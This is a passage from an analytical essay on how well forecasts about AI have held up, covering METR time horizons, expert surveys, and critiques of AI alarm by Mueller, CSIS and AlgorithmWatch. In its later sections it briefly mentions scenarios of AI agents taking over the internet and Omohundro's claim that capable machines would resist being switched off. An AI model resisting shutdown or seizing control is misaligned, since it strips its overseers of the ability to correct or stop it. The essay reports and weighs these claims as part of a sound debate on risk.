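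These dates are easy to misread, because they leave out the possibility that it never happens. The median expert put an 80 per cent chance on its happening before 2100. Combined with the conditional dates, that makes roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and a 20 per cent chance by 2039. (Medians of different people's answers don't multiply exactly, so these are approximations.)

The panel's short-range forecasts were out of date within weeks. The evaluator METR measures the longest software task an AI model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. It calls this the model's time horizon. When the survey opened on 20 April, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR announced that a preview of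 Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3.1 hours.

Experts expected the horizon to reach eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Horizons at the easier standard of 50 per cent success had been doubling about every seven months for years. At that rate, Mythos's horizon of three hours would grow to eight in early 2027.

Todd sat on the same panel and lists similar misses. Todd expected AI to score 32 per cent by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Most of the panel expected a lower score. AI scored 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. But most of the panel correctly predicted that AI would not yet have had a large effect on economic growth or employment. Kokotajlo, by contrast, forecast AI's abilities well and its effects on society less well.

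People on the panel have been raising their estimates of how much AI will affect society by 2040. An average can rise because different people are answering, a problem *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* raises about forecasts in general. To avoid it, the institute compared the answers that the same 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated AI's effect on a scale where 7 is a technology like the credit card and 8 is one like electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

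### Position or method?

People with a stake in AI have made smaller errors about its recent abilities than people without one. AI experts did better than superforecasters in the tournament, and the public made larger errors than either group on several of the panel's questions. If the strong form of the filtering claim were right, people with a stake would have made the larger errors. The climate forecasts are a reason not to conclude that a stake improves judgement. People may simply expect more of whatever they work on, and AI happened to be a field where expecting more was right.

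Older evidence can't settle the matter. Armstrong and colleagues found hardly any difference between the dates experts and non-experts predicted for human-level AI. But Muehlhauser found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts in a similar collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, and people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012. The collection is therefore not a representative sample of experts or non-experts.

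A forecaster's method is a better predictor of error. Forecasters who extended a measured trend mostly beat those who relied on a general impression of the problem's difficulty, and the tournament's trend rule did as well as the combined judgement of 169 people. When trend forecasters were wrong about recent abilities, they often expected progress to be too slow. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the best model had a time horizon of about five hours at 50 per cent success. The old trend implied a little under 20 hours by December, and Cotra guessed 24 to allow for some acceleration. The next model, released two and a half months after the last, reached about 12 hours.

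That measurement was very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the models had begun to finish nearly every task in the test. By November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research were also getting harder to measure. The best method for forecasting AI is therefore losing some of its data as the stakes rise.

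Arguments from incentives have a worse record. They conclude that a forecast is probably false because someone profits if people believe it. The science writer Philip Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. Many have been wrong, including predictions by Musk and Amodei. But readers who discounted everything the companies predicted were further from the truth than the companies were. When Todd argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, many accused him of believing chief executives' hype, but the article's figures for 2026 turned out to be too low.

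An incentive to make a claim is still a good reason to check it. But it can't replace the checking, because a company has the same incentive to say its product will improve whether or not it will.

All of this concerns what machines can do. Even a forecaster who predicts benchmark results very well has no measured trend to extend when predicting whether a superintelligent machine would obey.

### Other reasons to reject an accurate warning

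If people in institutions don't filter out accurate forecasts, something else has to explain why Wiener, Dreyfus and Omohundro met so much resistance.

Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, gave the classic account of a missed warning in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). American authorities had many signs in 1941 that Japan would attack, but far more signs pointed elsewhere, and the right ones stood out only in hindsight. When accurate warnings are rare, even a good judge will believe many mistaken ones. Suppose one warning in ten is accurate, and a careful reader judges any warning correctly four times out of five. Out of 100 warnings, this reader will believe 8 accurate ones and 18 mistaken ones, so more than two-thirds of the warnings he believes are mistaken. He will probably respond by demanding more evidence, and will then miss more of the accurate ones.

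Dozens of people named dates, and the dates were scattered over a century, so noise is a good explanation for why these people were neglected. It doesn't explain the neglect of the Serbelloni meeting, where the researchers had already identified and listed the right signals.

Officials can also have good reasons to discount a warning without a date, because they have to decide what to fund this year and other dangers are certain to arrive sooner. But each date is an extra claim, as the physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*. Saying that AI could kill everyone by 2030 means that within four years dangerous systems will exist, somebody will deploy them, and they will defeat the safeguards and succeed in killing everyone. Each step needs its own argument, and multiplying guesses for each can mislead because the steps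 may depend on one another. So warners who give a date to keep officials from postponing action are probably wrong.

People who make the filtering claim usually think money explains it. Money surely influenced some company employees, and AI researchers had twice lost funding after promising too much. But if money explained most of the rejections, people with no financial stake should have judged the warnings better, and superforecasters and journalists did not. What changed for researchers between the 2022 and 2023 surveys was that they had used ChatGPT. Their financial interests stayed much the same, and if anything, the boom gave them more to lose by calling AI dangerous.

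That suggests a dislike of speculation, which people with no stake in AI can share. In 2015 Matthews considered himself "a grumpy empiricist". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not the idea of a machine that could outsmart a person. He still thinks that kind of speculation has many difficulties, though it worked surprisingly well in this case.

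AI researchers had another reason for this dislike. Drew McDermott wrote in 1976 that the field had always been "on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery" (quoted by Muehlhauser). People in that position avoid being associated with anyone who seems like a crackpot. Money and distaste are hard to separate as motives, since a field that looks like crackpottery also loses its grants. But distaste better explains why so many people changed their minds when a machine began to talk, and why Matthews, who had no grant to lose, made the same mistake.

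Waiting for a demonstration before believing a forecast would have worked well against most of the mistaken forecasts since 1950. But a demonstration may come too late to be useful, as Wiener argued about criticism.

### Mueller's list of failed alarms

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) argues that the alarm about AI repeats earlier ones. After the First World War, statesmen predicted that the next war would wipe out European civilisation with gas, but when it came, armies hardly used gas. H. G. Wells then announced that the end of everything was close at hand. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war, but a decade later the Cold War was ending with scarcely a shot fired. Japan, China and terrorism followed as supposed menaces before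 AI.

*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes the same case by citing forecasts of famine and overpopulation from the 1960s and 1970s. It calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

The most obvious weakness of these lists is that they are selective. Mueller collects alarms that failed, as others collect warnings that came true, and neither kind of list shows how often warnings prove right. No list could include a correct warning of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write it. Some of the entries are also less reassuring than they look. The war that followed the predictions about gas killed tens of millions of people by other means. An alarm that people acted on in time is not a false alarm, and farmers prevented many of the forecast famines by planting new, high-yielding wheat and rice.

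Mueller approvingly quotes a *New York Times* editorial arguing that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". That is probably true, but people rarely decide to restrain something nobody has warned them about. His essay doesn't address how much the alarm over nuclear weapons contributed to restraint, which is a hard question for historians.

His list is still a good reason to start from a low estimate when somebody predicts the end of civilisation. But it is much stronger evidence against people like Morgenthau, who was certain and wrong, than against people who gave a 10 per cent chance of disaster. If ten unrelated warnings each gave a 10 per cent chance, and all those estimates were accurate, there would still be about a 35 per cent chance that none of the disasters happened. Even ten quiet outcomes would therefore be weak evidence against the people who issued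 the warnings.

Mueller sees this too and criticizes them for it, writing that if everyone is still here in ten years, the alarmists can proclaim "that they were 90 percent right". This is a real defect, because surviving one decade should hardly change anyone's opinion of a 10 per cent forecast, so it is almost impossible to hold anyone to it. The remedy is to ask the same people for claims that can be tested sooner. Wells and Morgenthau made no such claims, but some of the people warning about AI have. Amodei said that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet by September 2027. Omohundro's claim that capable machines would resist being switched off could be tested as soon as such machines existed, and the results have been mixed but informative.

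### AlgorithmWatch on the uses of alarm

AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, makes a complaint that is nearly the opposite of the filtering claim. Its head of journalism, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026), argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that companies promote warnings about the distant future to draw attention away from the harm they are doing now.

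He begins with the heads of American cigarette companies, who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. Other industries copied them, and even nuclear power companies always played down the chance of a disaster. AI companies, by contrast, announce that their own product could end civilisation.

Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. American and European official documents from 2016 and 2021 described AI risks such as discrimination and never mentioned the collapse of society. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Musk and other executives signed a call to pause the training of large models, but none of them paused. That September, the president of the European Commission repeated a warning about extinction that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had signed, and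 moments later praised voluntary rules that the companies had designed. Within months she was pressing to weaken the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts anyone planned this in a secret meeting and thinks the companies simply noticed that it worked.

The signers' failure to pause and the praise for voluntary rules are both strong points, and the firings at Google fit as well. Gebru and Mitchell had written mainly about harms that were already happening, and within three years of the firings, companies were signing statements about extinction. Companies would produce this record if they rejected warnings that would cost them money now and repeated those that would cost them nothing until later. In that case, the filtering claim and Kayser-Bril's argument would both be partly right.

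But the companies did not invent the warning. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026) describes the story of AI destroying humanity as one that the industry itself has imposed. Yet in 1959, when there was no AI industry, Good wrote about machines exterminating the human race. The Serbelloni group's list and Omohundro's chess robot also came long before companies were selling language models. The warning could have been true in 1959 even if it was useful to companies in 2023. Similarly, the cigarette makers were wrong because smoking damages lungs, and their motives explain only why they kept denying it.

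It is also unclear whether worry about extinction crowds out other worries. In Grace and colleagues' survey, more than half of the researchers thought AI's effects on misinformation, authoritarian control and inequality deserved substantial or extreme concern, and many feared something far worse. The AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024 still included rules on discrimination and deepfakes.

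Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, describes executives doing the reverse of what Kayser-Bril describes. "This is not a marketing stunt," he wrote on leaving the company in September 2026, in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). According to him, senior people use milder words with the press than in private, to sound sensible. This is only one person's account, but others backed his warning even though doing so somewhat damaged the industry's reputation. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, as seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

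Kayser-Bril's theory could be tested by looking at what companies do when a warning becomes expensive for them. If they talk about extinction only to avoid regulation, they should stop as soon as governments start writing binding rules because of it. Some companies have already delayed or shelved models at a modest cost, but no government has yet imposed rules strict enough to test whether companies would drop the warnings.
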